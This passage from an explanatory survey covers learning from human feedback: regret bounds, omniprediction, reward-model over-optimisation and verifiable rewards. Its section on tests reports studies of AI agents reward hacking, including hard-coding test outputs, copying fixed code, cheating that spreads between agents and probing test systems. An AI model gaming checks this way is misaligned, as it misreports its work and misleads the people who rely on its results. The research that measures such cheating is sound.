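ordinary regret ≤ regularised regret + βT ln(1/π_ref(y*)).

Reducing β shrinks the last term, but the bound on the regularised regret is proportional to 1/β. If β = 1/√T, the total again grows as √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The logarithmic rate is therefore a guarantee about the regularised objective and does not give a faster way to reach the highest reward.

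### When the true reward is outside the class

The √T and ln T results for language models both assume that the learner's class of candidates contains the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate in the class. Their bound on the regularised regret then has an extra term of order

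ζ²T/β,

which grows in proportion to T. For tasks with H steps, the extra term is multiplied by H³.

Under the KL penalty, the harm from a stand-in reward depends on the square of its error. If the error is at most e, the squared-error inequality behind the logarithmic rate limits the loss to e²/β per round. The general bound for a stand-in objective adds 2eT over T rounds, or 2e per round. With e = 0.05 and β = 1, the limits are 0.0025 and 0.1 per round. The squared-error bound loses its advantage once β falls below e/2. The comparator is again the regularised optimum.

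Hong and colleagues show how the logarithmic guarantee weakens when the class is wrong, but their learner receives noisy numerical rewards, and they leave comparisons to future work. Their main algorithms also need to know ζ in advance.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers sometimes care only about the quality of the final choice, not of the options tried during the experiment. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, study how to choose the best language model for each prompt after T comparisons. They define regret as how far the final choice is expected to fall short of the best one, so comparisons involving weak models count toward T but don't themselves add to regret.

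The method compares a pair of models more often when the result is harder to predict. If one model beats another with probability m, the pair's weight is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair with a 90% favourite. Its final regret provably shrinks as 1/√T, and no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. The proof requires every win probability to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and the estimates of these probabilities to improve quickly enough.

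The Bradley-Terry model does not have to be true, but if it is false, the target changes. Roy and colleagues define the best option as the one with the highest score in the closest-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The fit depends on how much weight each pair receives, so they fix the weights in advance. With equal weights, the best option is the Borda winner. In the example where raters split 60% to 40%, the method would therefore learn to choose B, although most raters prefer A. Its regret would still shrink to zero, because it is measured against B.

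### Averages and single errors

Chen, Chi and colleagues note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a regret bound can give a guarantee about a learned policy under suitable conditions. One way is to keep the policy from a randomly chosen round, since that policy's expected shortfall equals the average regret. But a low average does not rule out a single very serious error.

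Suppose a disaster is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. Most of these theorems need losses on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1, so a disaster has a loss of 1 and an ordinary mistake has a loss of 0.0001. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is only 0.001 per round, but it allows 1,000 disasters. Even a logarithmic bound of 14 allows 14. A bound of 1,000 also barely limits ordinary mistakes, because a learner that made one in every round would have a regret of 100.

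Regret measured in win probabilities can barely distinguish a bad response from a disastrous one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a score of −5 wins 0.7% of the time against an opponent with a score of 0, and a response with a score of −50 practically never wins. The two add almost the same amount to the regret, although the second may be far more harmful.

Developers can have people compare a chatbot's responses before any user sees them, but with a robot or a car, the comparison may come too late to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues require the learner to have made every attempt that people compare, so if an attempt ends in a crash, the crash happens before anyone can say that the other attempt was better.

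## Predictions that serve many losses chosen later

The methods described so far try to learn what people want before the learner acts for them. Another approach is to learn what is likely to happen and leave the choice of loss to whoever later acts on the forecast. Autor and colleagues' X-ray results already favoured learning probabilities first and applying the loss afterwards.

If a hospital knew the true probability of illness for every patient, each user of the forecasts could calculate the expected loss of every action and choose the action with the lowest. But true probabilities are very hard to learn. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, cite a classical bound for smoothly varying probabilities. With k numerical features and n examples, the average error can't in general shrink faster than 1/n^(1/(k+2)). With 10 features, halving the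 error can take 4,096 times as much data. So researchers look for forecasts that are safe to act on even when they differ from the true probabilities.

### Calibration

Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor p is calibrated if

E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every forecast v that it makes. Of all the patients with a forecast of 0.3, for example, 30% should fall ill.

Suppose 100 patients each have a forecast probability of illness of 0.3. A clinic that can offer them a cheap further test assigns a loss of 9 to a missed illness and 1 to a needless test. It therefore tests patients whose forecast is above 0.1, which includes all 100. A surgeon who assigns a loss of 1 to both a missed illness and a needless operation operates only when the forecast is above 0.5, so none of these patients has surgery.

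| Patients who really fall ill | Clinic's cost | Clinic's cost if it did nothing | Surgeon's cost | Surgeon's cost if he operated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 270 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 540 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 95 | 45 | 5 | 95 |

In the first row, the forecast is calibrated and both users decide correctly. If 60 patients fall ill, the surgeon makes the wrong decision, and if only 5 do, the clinic does. An error does harm only when the forecast and the real frequency are on opposite sides of a user's threshold, so both decisions would still be correct with 20 illnesses. But a forecaster who doesn't know the thresholds can't tell which errors are harmless.

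Calibration gives every user who acts on the forecasts two guarantees. Their average loss is what they would calculate from the forecasts, and no other way of turning forecasts into actions would do better. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that "no regrets" holds for all proper losses exactly when the predictor is calibrated.

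A predictor can be close to calibrated and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose half of all patients have a forecast of 0.49 and all fall ill, while the other half have a forecast of 0.51 and none do. Moving every forecast by 0.01, to 0.5, would make the predictor perfectly calibrated, yet the surgeon operates on the 0.51 group, who are exactly the wrong people. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, study the remedy of adding a little random noise to each forecast before acting on it. The surgeon would then be wrong about half the time, as he would be with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone.

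Perfect calibration is still a weak property. Suppose half the patients have a fever, and 55% of them fall ill, compared with 5% of the rest. A forecast of 0.3 for everyone is calibrated, but using it gives the clinic a loss of 70 per 100 patients and the surgeon a loss of 30. If they ignored the forecast and acted only on patients with a fever, their losses would fall to 45 and 25.

### Omnipredictors

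Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, proposed a stronger goal that rules out such cases. Fix a class L of losses and a class H of rival rules, such as "act if the patient has a fever". A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L,

E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε.

Here k(p) is the action a that minimises p ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p) ℓ(a, 0), the expected loss for someone who believes the forecast p. Computing k requires knowing the loss but no further data. The best rival may also differ between losses, while the predictor stays the same.

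The motivating case is a forecast of whether someone has an infectious disease. The same forecast might inform decisions about whether that person may go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and later treatments may bring risks that nobody foresaw when the predictor was trained.

A single rule from H generally can't do this. In one of their examples, each case has two positive features, and the probability of the event is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The surgeon should act when x₁ is greater than x₂, and the clinic when x₁ is greater than x₂/9. These boundaries are lines at different angles, so no single weighted sum of the features gives both, whatever cutoff each user applies. An omnipredictor has to do as well as the best linear rule for each user, so it can't be a linear rule itself.

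### Correcting the predictor until it passes every test

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest proof that omnipredictors work. The proof uses a simulated world in which the forecasts are true, so that a patient with a forecast of 0.3 falls ill with probability 0.3, and where acting on the forecast is the best policy for every loss. If the average loss of acting on the forecast differs by at most ε between the real and simulated worlds, and the same is true of following any rival, then the 2e bound for a stand-in objective applies, with the simulated loss as the stand-in. In the real world, acting on the forecast is therefore at most 2ε worse than following any rival. Here, though, the learner can measure the gap between real and simulated loss, because it has data on the real outcomes.

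The gap also has a simple form. Write Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) for how much the outcome matters when the action is a. For any rule a(x), the real loss minus the simulated loss is

E[(y − p(x)) Δ(a(x))].

So each test checks whether the forecast's errors are correlated with a known function of the case. Passing the tests built from rival rules is called multiaccuracy, and calibration takes care of the tests built from the user's own actions. In outline, the algorithm is:

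1. Search for a test function c, with values between −1 and 1, for which s = E[c(x)(y − p(x))] is larger than a tolerance α.
2. Add s·c(x) to every forecast, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
3. Recalibrate, by replacing each forecast with the actual frequency among the cases that received it.
4. Repeat until no test fails.

Step 2 lowers the average squared error by at least 2s² − s² = s², and step 3 never raises it. The squared error starts at 1 or less, so with α = 0.05 the algorithm makes at most 400 corrections. In the fever example, let c be 1 for patients with a fever and −1 for the rest. Then s = 0.25, and one correction changes the forecasts from 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.05, which are the true frequencies. Step 1 is the hard part, since finding a failing test is itself a learning problem.

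The original 2021 proof used multicalibration, which researchers in algorithmic fairness had introduced in 2018. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated overall and within each of many overlapping groups. Among patients with the same forecast, a rival's actions are then almost uncorrelated with who falls ill, so the rival gains almost nothing by varying its actions from patient to patient. If the loss is convex, using the average of those actions for every patient would do about as well, and the best single action is the one that minimizes expected loss under the forecast. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues show that multicalibration can fail for nonconvex losses.

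### How much data it takes

Learning a rule for one loss takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The 2022 algorithm needed about 1/ε¹⁰. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) reduced this to the single-loss rate of 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, for a very broad class of losses that includes every bounded proper loss.

They achieved this by weakening the calibration requirement. Full calibration needs many cases at each exact forecast. But every proper loss is a sum of losses that each have a single threshold, so forecasts only need to be right on average among all the cases below each threshold, which pools far more data. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the older approach, which combines calibration by the usual measure with multiaccuracy, can't match this rate because it needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 examples.

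| Goal | Examples grow as | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising one loss | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Omniprediction, 2022 algorithm | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Omniprediction, 2025 algorithm | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy together | at least 1/ε^2.5 | 1,800 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of H, so it compares only the growth.

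Okoroafor and colleagues' predictor makes random forecasts, so two identical patients can get different ones. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed it in general without needing more data. Making the random choices once, in advance, does not always work. In their example, half the patients never fall ill and half always do. The first kind get a forecast of 1/3 two times in three and 2/3 otherwise, and the second kind get the reverse. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if each kind of patient always gets the same one of the two forecasts, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth instead estimate a range for each kind of patient, which is narrower the more often that kind appears in the data, and allow only forecasts near that range.

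### Any group, more outcomes and fairness

Users may also care about different groups of people. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries each have their own loss and their own group of patients. A panpredictor does nearly as well as the best rival for every loss within every named group. The allowed error is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of the population, so with ε = 0.01 it rises to 0.1 for a group containing 1% of patients. The paper's algorithm needs about 1/ε² examples if its forecasts are randomized and about 1/ε³ if they are deterministic. Noarov and Roth reduced the number for deterministic forecasts to about 1/ε².

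Predicting more than two possible outcomes takes many more examples. For k outcomes, the method of Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, needs about (1/ε)^(k+1) examples. With ε = 0.05, that is 160,000 for three outcomes and 64 million for five, again ignoring constants. They note that exponential growth in k is unavoidable for any method that relies on calibration and multiaccuracy.

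A narrower goal can require fewer examples. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, consider linear rivals of limited size and a family of smooth losses. This family excludes the clinic and the surgeon because their decisions switch abruptly at a threshold. About 1/ε² examples are enough for two or three outcomes. For four or more, the best possible rate is unknown except for features with a special geometry. They also prove that, with two outcomes, one weighted sum of the features, passed through an increasing curve, can match every such rival on every loss in the family. However, they don't guarantee that their general learning method runs quickly.

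Omniprediction grew out of research on fairness, but it does not guarantee fairness. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that an omnipredictor need not be right on average. Suppose half of all patients fall ill, but in a pattern that no rival rule can detect. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone is then an omnipredictor, since no rival rule can do noticeably better. Changing the forecast to 1 for everyone who will fall ill can only help users, so the new predictor is also an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 0.75 when the real rate is 0.5, and it gives every healthy patient a risk of 50%.

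Such a predictor guarantees a version of "no regrets" relative to the rivals, but not "no surprises". Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a stronger requirement rules it out. If the advantage over every rival must be about the same in the real and simulated worlds, the predictor has to pass both the multiaccuracy and calibration tests. Since "no regrets" alone does not ensure accurate risks for each group, a hospital that wants them has to require them separately.

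### Forecasting online

In the online version, the learner sees a case xₜ, announces a forecast pₜ, and then sees the outcome yₜ. The cases and outcomes need not be random. For each loss, regret compares users who act on the forecasts with the best rival in hindsight, and the learner tries to keep this regret low for every loss at once.

Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, describe a method that builds on Hedge. It relies on the fact that a user's regret in one round, compared with a rival whose action is h, is at most

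[Δ(k(p)) − Δ(h)] (y − p).

With finitely many rivals and losses, each round works as follows:

1. Treat every pair of a rival and a loss as an option, and weight the options as Hedge does.
2. Average the square brackets over all pairs, using these weights, to get a number G(p) for each possible forecast p.
3. Choose a forecast, or a random mixture of two neighbouring ones, for which G(p)(y − p) is at most about zero on average whether y turns out to be 0 or 1.
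4. See the outcome, and raise the weight of the pairs for which the expression above was positive.

Step 3 is always possible. If G(1) is at least 0, a forecast of 1 works, and if G(0) is at most 0, a forecast of 0 works. Otherwise G changes from positive to negative between 0 and 1, and the learner mixes the forecasts on either side of the change so that their values of G cancel. The weighted total then stays near zero, and Hedge guarantees that no single pair's total is much higher. With N rivals and M losses, every user's regret is at most of order √(T ln(NM)).

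*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* also takes this route from ordinary online learning (2026), and covers more than two outcomes.

What the learner can achieve depends heavily on which losses users may choose afterwards:

| Losses to be served at once | Regret grows as | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A finite set of mixable proper losses | no growth with T | – |
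| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| All losses with a fixed limit on their slope | √T | 1,000 |
| All bounded proper losses | T | at least 83,000 |

A loss is mixable if it is curved enough that, for any weighted mixture of forecasts, a single forecast can replace the mixture whatever the outcome. Squared error and the log loss are mixable. Liu and colleagues prove that the T^(1/3) rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. The table again omits constants, except in the last row, where Liu and colleagues prove that regret can be at least T/12 even with only two rivals.

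Their proof of the result in the last row uses fair coin flips as outcomes. After each flip, an adversary picks the next case so that some threshold still separates the cases with outcome 1 from the cases with outcome 0. When the flips are over, the adversary chooses a loss that jumps at that threshold, and one of the two rivals turns out to have made no mistakes, while the learner could only guess the flips. Learning from independent examples avoids this problem because the next case doesn't depend on earlier outcomes.

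### Tests that stay valid when the loss comes later

Scientists face the same problem when they decide how serious a false alarm is only after seeing the data. The usual p-value guarantee is that, if a drug has no effect, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α, but this holds only for a level α fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher reports the strictest of the levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that the result passes, and a false alarm at level α carries a loss of 1/α. For a level fixed in advance, the expected loss is at most 1. For this researcher, it is 0.04/0.05 + 0.009/0.01 + 0.001/0.001 = 2.7. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022), the statistician Peter Grünwald replaces the p-value with an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the drug has no effect. The researcher rejects "no effect" at level α when the e-value is at least 1/α. The loss from a false alarm is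 then never more than the e-value, so the expected loss is at most 1 however the researcher chose α. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues prove in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) that good tests of this kind have to be based on e-values. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the guarantee also covers decisions other than rejecting or not rejecting, even when the available decisions depend on the data, as when a scientist has different recommendations to offer after different results.

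### What the outcome has to be

Omniprediction lets the loss be chosen after training, provided that someone observes the outcome y and the loss depends only on that outcome and the action. Balakrishnan and colleagues state these conditions and also require the classes of losses, groups and rivals to be fixed before training. A loss that counts a missed illness as worse in a child than in an adult depends on age as well as the outcome and action, although a panpredictor can serve each age group separately.

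The question "Did the patient recover?" meets these conditions well. The hospital finds out the answer, and a doctor, an insurer and a relative can each apply their own loss function to it without having revealed that function before training. But treatment may change the outcome, in which case the doctor cannot use a forecast based on past treatment to predict what a new treatment would do.

Gibbs and Tibshirani suggest a similar use for language models, where a forecast gives the chance that an answer contains an error and each user decides whether to trust the answer. This works for claims that somebody can later check.

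"Was the advice good?" is different, because nobody observes the answer. A developer can record whether the user clicked "thumbs up" and forecast that instead. Suppose an excellent answer gets a thumbs up 90% of the time, a flattering but bad one 80%, and a sound but blunt one 60%. If somebody later gives a thumbs up the value v₁ and a thumbs down the value v₀, an answer with probability p of a thumbs up is worth

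v₀ + p(v₁ − v₀).

Whatever the two values are, this ranks the answers in the order 90, 80, 60, in the reverse order, or all equal. The flattering answer never ranks last, so no choice of values puts the excellent answer first, the blunt one second and the flattering one last, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the loss can be chosen freely.

The developer could instead ask experts to label each piece of advice as good or bad, and predict their labels. But the experts would then have to decide what counts as good before training, the judgement omniprediction was supposed to postpone. Recording more about what happened, such as whether the person followed the advice, lost money or regretted it, would let later users choose losses that depend on those facts. But ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and with Hu and colleagues' method the number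 of examples needed would grow as (1/ε)^1,025.

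## What happens when a stand-in objective is optimised hard

A developer who trains a chatbot to earn thumbs up, or to score well on a reward model fitted to comparisons, is using a stand-in objective. Training searches for the answers with the highest scores, so if some bad answers score far too high, it tends to find them.

Optimising a stand-in objective hard can lead to a bad result even when its average error is small. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers. It gives 999 of them their true values, the highest of which is 1, but it gives the last answer, which is worth 0, a score of 1.01. The average error is about 0.001, yet a learner that picks the highest-scoring answer gets a value of 0 when it could have had 1.

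### Coverage

A small average error does give some protection if the learner's behaviour stays close to the data behind that average. Coverage is the extent to which the training data include what the optimised learner will do. Let μ(y) be the share of the training data with answer y, let π(y) be the probability that the learner gives it, and let C be the largest value of π(y)/μ(y). Then

Σ π(y) error(y) ≤ C Σ μ(y) error(y),

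so the average error on the learner's own answers is at most C times the average error on the training data. If we compare the learner only with alternatives that have the same limit C, this product can replace e in the a + 2e bound.

Best-of-n sampling shows how this works. The original model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This can't make any answer more than n times as common as before, so C is at most n if the training data came from the original model. If that model gives each of the thousand answers equally often, the results are:

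| n | Chance of giving the worthless answer | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.01 |

The limit also restricts how much the learner can gain. With n = 10, the learner gives any particular answer at most 1% of the time, even if that answer is by far the best.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical patterns that break down when a government uses them to control the economy. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern version to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and some of the ideas behind it to the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1969.

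David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in 2018:

- **Regressional.** The score is the true value plus noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky. If value and noise follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 better.
- **Extremal.** The score is accurate for ordinary answers but not for extreme ones. Longer answers may be better in the training data, but a trained model may write answers far longer than any of them.
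- **Causal.** The score rewards something that goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- **Adversarial.** The learner manipulates the score.

Gao and colleagues point out that under simple regressional noise, true quality improves less than the score does, but higher-scoring answers are never worse on average. A fall in true quality therefore needs another explanation.

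### Measuring over-optimisation

To see when true quality starts to fall, researchers need to judge a very large number of answers, which is expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true values. They call it the gold model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher score.
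3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and followed both scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in gold score closely followed

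R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone by the time d is twice as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses.

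These curves describe one type of experiment, but the formula for best-of-n did predict new results. Gao and colleagues settled on it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then fitted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score could rise further before it fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same point.

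Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If a developer trains a new proxy in each of k equal stages, each stage covers a distance of d/k, and the total gain becomes

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The last term is the benefit. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

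The experiment's main limitation is that it measures only the gap between a proxy and the labels that trained it. If real raters prefer flattering answers, their labels also differ from what people want, and the gold score would not measure that difference.

### Later experiments

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

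Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, training is like picking from a list of responses whose true values are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The best of n such draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above average, and picking it requires a KL divergence of about ln n. So a model that moves by a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and choosing among responses that nobody has compared gains nothing on average. Together, these limits give

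gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt.

The formula implies that a developer should stop the model once it has moved by about ln(pM), and that more data raises this limit slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over this range of M, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, a fit that accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M without the square root fitted just as well, so the experiment supports very slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. The labels also came from a model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

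### The KL penalty and heavy tails

The standard precaution in RLHF is the KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to the original on average. Coverage requires a limit on the largest ratio of π(y) to π_ref(y), which the KL penalty does not provide.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the stand-in reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence from the original model as close to zero as we like, while its true value is no better than the original model's.

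Suppose a model gives answers with an error above x with probability 10/x, and otherwise behaves as before. If errors are never negative, these answers alone add at least 10 to the average reward. The table shows the divergence this requires when the original probability of such an answer was 1/x² (heavy tail) and when it was e^(−x) (light tail).

| Error above | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
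|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model gives some answers 10 million times as often as before, yet its KL divergence is almost zero. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 however extreme the answers are.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then reducing the penalty towards zero makes the true value grow without limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of the true value.

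Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. On 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the reward model Starling 7B-alpha roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They also searched for sequences of text with unusually high scores. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely for these reward models, although other sources of reward may have heavier tails. A developer can also prevent such failure by capping the reward.

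Even without heavy tails, the penalty may do little more than slow training down. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Pessimism

Another remedy is to score each answer by a low estimate of its value, so that an answer can't win just because little is known about it. Let r̂(y) be the estimated reward and b(y) a margin of error, and suppose the true reward r(y) is always within b(y) of the estimate. The learner picks the answer h with the highest r̂ − b. For any other answer g,

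r(h) ≥ r̂(h) − b(h) ≥ r̂(g) − b(g) ≥ r(g) − 2b(g).

The learner's shortfall is at most twice the margin for g, and the margins for the other answers don't affect this bound. The data therefore only need to cover one very good answer, which is much easier than covering every answer the learner might find. In the example with a thousand answers, the worthless one needs a margin of at least 1.01, so its low estimate is at most 0. If the best answer has a margin of 0.05, its low estimate is 0.95, and the learner picks an answer worth at least 0.90.

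According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved a similar result for comparisons in 2023. The model that results from ordinary maximum likelihood can fail, while a pessimistic version succeeds if the data provide enough coverage.

Valid margins are hard to find. Statistical margins shrink as the data grow, but they don't account for errors that every rater makes. Developers often train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it.

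### Worst-case regret

Pessimism can also be too cautious. A learner that judges each policy by its value under the worst plausible reward may ignore useful information about which answer is probably better. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret compares the learner, under each plausible reward, with the policy that would have been best under that reward.

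The set of plausible rewards contains every distribution of rewards close enough to the estimate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet show that only the average reward of each answer matters. In the version they use for training, the plausible averages for a prompt are those whose differences from the estimates, added up over all answers, come to at most δ. The worst-case regret of a policy π is then

δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πⱼ r̂ⱼ.

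In the worst case, the whole error falls on the single answer with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, which scores well but which the policy rarely gives.

Suppose two answers have estimated rewards of 1 and 0.8, and δ = 0.5. A learner that always gives the first answer has a worst-case regret of 0.3, because the second might be worth 1.3. Giving the first answer 70% of the time minimises the worst-case regret, at 0.21. Maximising the worst-case value would mean giving each answer half the time, which ignores that the first looks better. The regret method returns to picking the highest score as δ shrinks and approaches an even split as δ grows.

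In a test with a separate gold model, the method's highest gold score during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for the older reinforcement learning method PPO, and 0.79 for worst-case value. These scores don't show whether a developer without a gold model would know when to stop training. The theory also assumes that the true average rewards are within δ of the estimates, and that the model can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. A real language model can't do the latter exactly.

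### Tests and proof checkers

For many tasks, developers now replace the fitted reward model with an automatic check. For example, a coding agent can earn a reward when its code passes every unit test, where each test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. The tests define success exactly, so nobody has to estimate the reward from noisy judgments.

Such checks have led to large gains. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks of mathematical answers and code. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

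But a test checks only particular inputs, so a program that should sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three correct outputs. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend. A learner can also pass tests by copying an existing solution. The US standards agency NIST describes agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past software bugs, that could look up later versions of the code in which programmers had already fixed the bugs.

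In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agents' work. Those instructions arguably made passing the tests the objective, so the figure partly measures how literally agents take such a statement.

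In the same experiments, cheating spread between agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. How often a single agent exploits a test may therefore be a poor guide to what a group of agents will do.

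Cheating also makes the measured score unreliable. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed the automatic check 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system.

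Proof checkers are harder to exploit. A program such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, and if the checker works correctly, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was trained on whether Lean accepted its proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The weak point is the translation into formal language, which people did by hand for those Olympiad problems. If a translator accidentally requires a whole number to be above 0 and below 1, no such number exists, and every claim about it has a valid but useless proof.

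### Rubrics and AI judges

Essays and medical advice can't be checked with unit tests, but developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. An AI model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total points. The meaning of the reward depends on both the criteria and how the judge interprets them.

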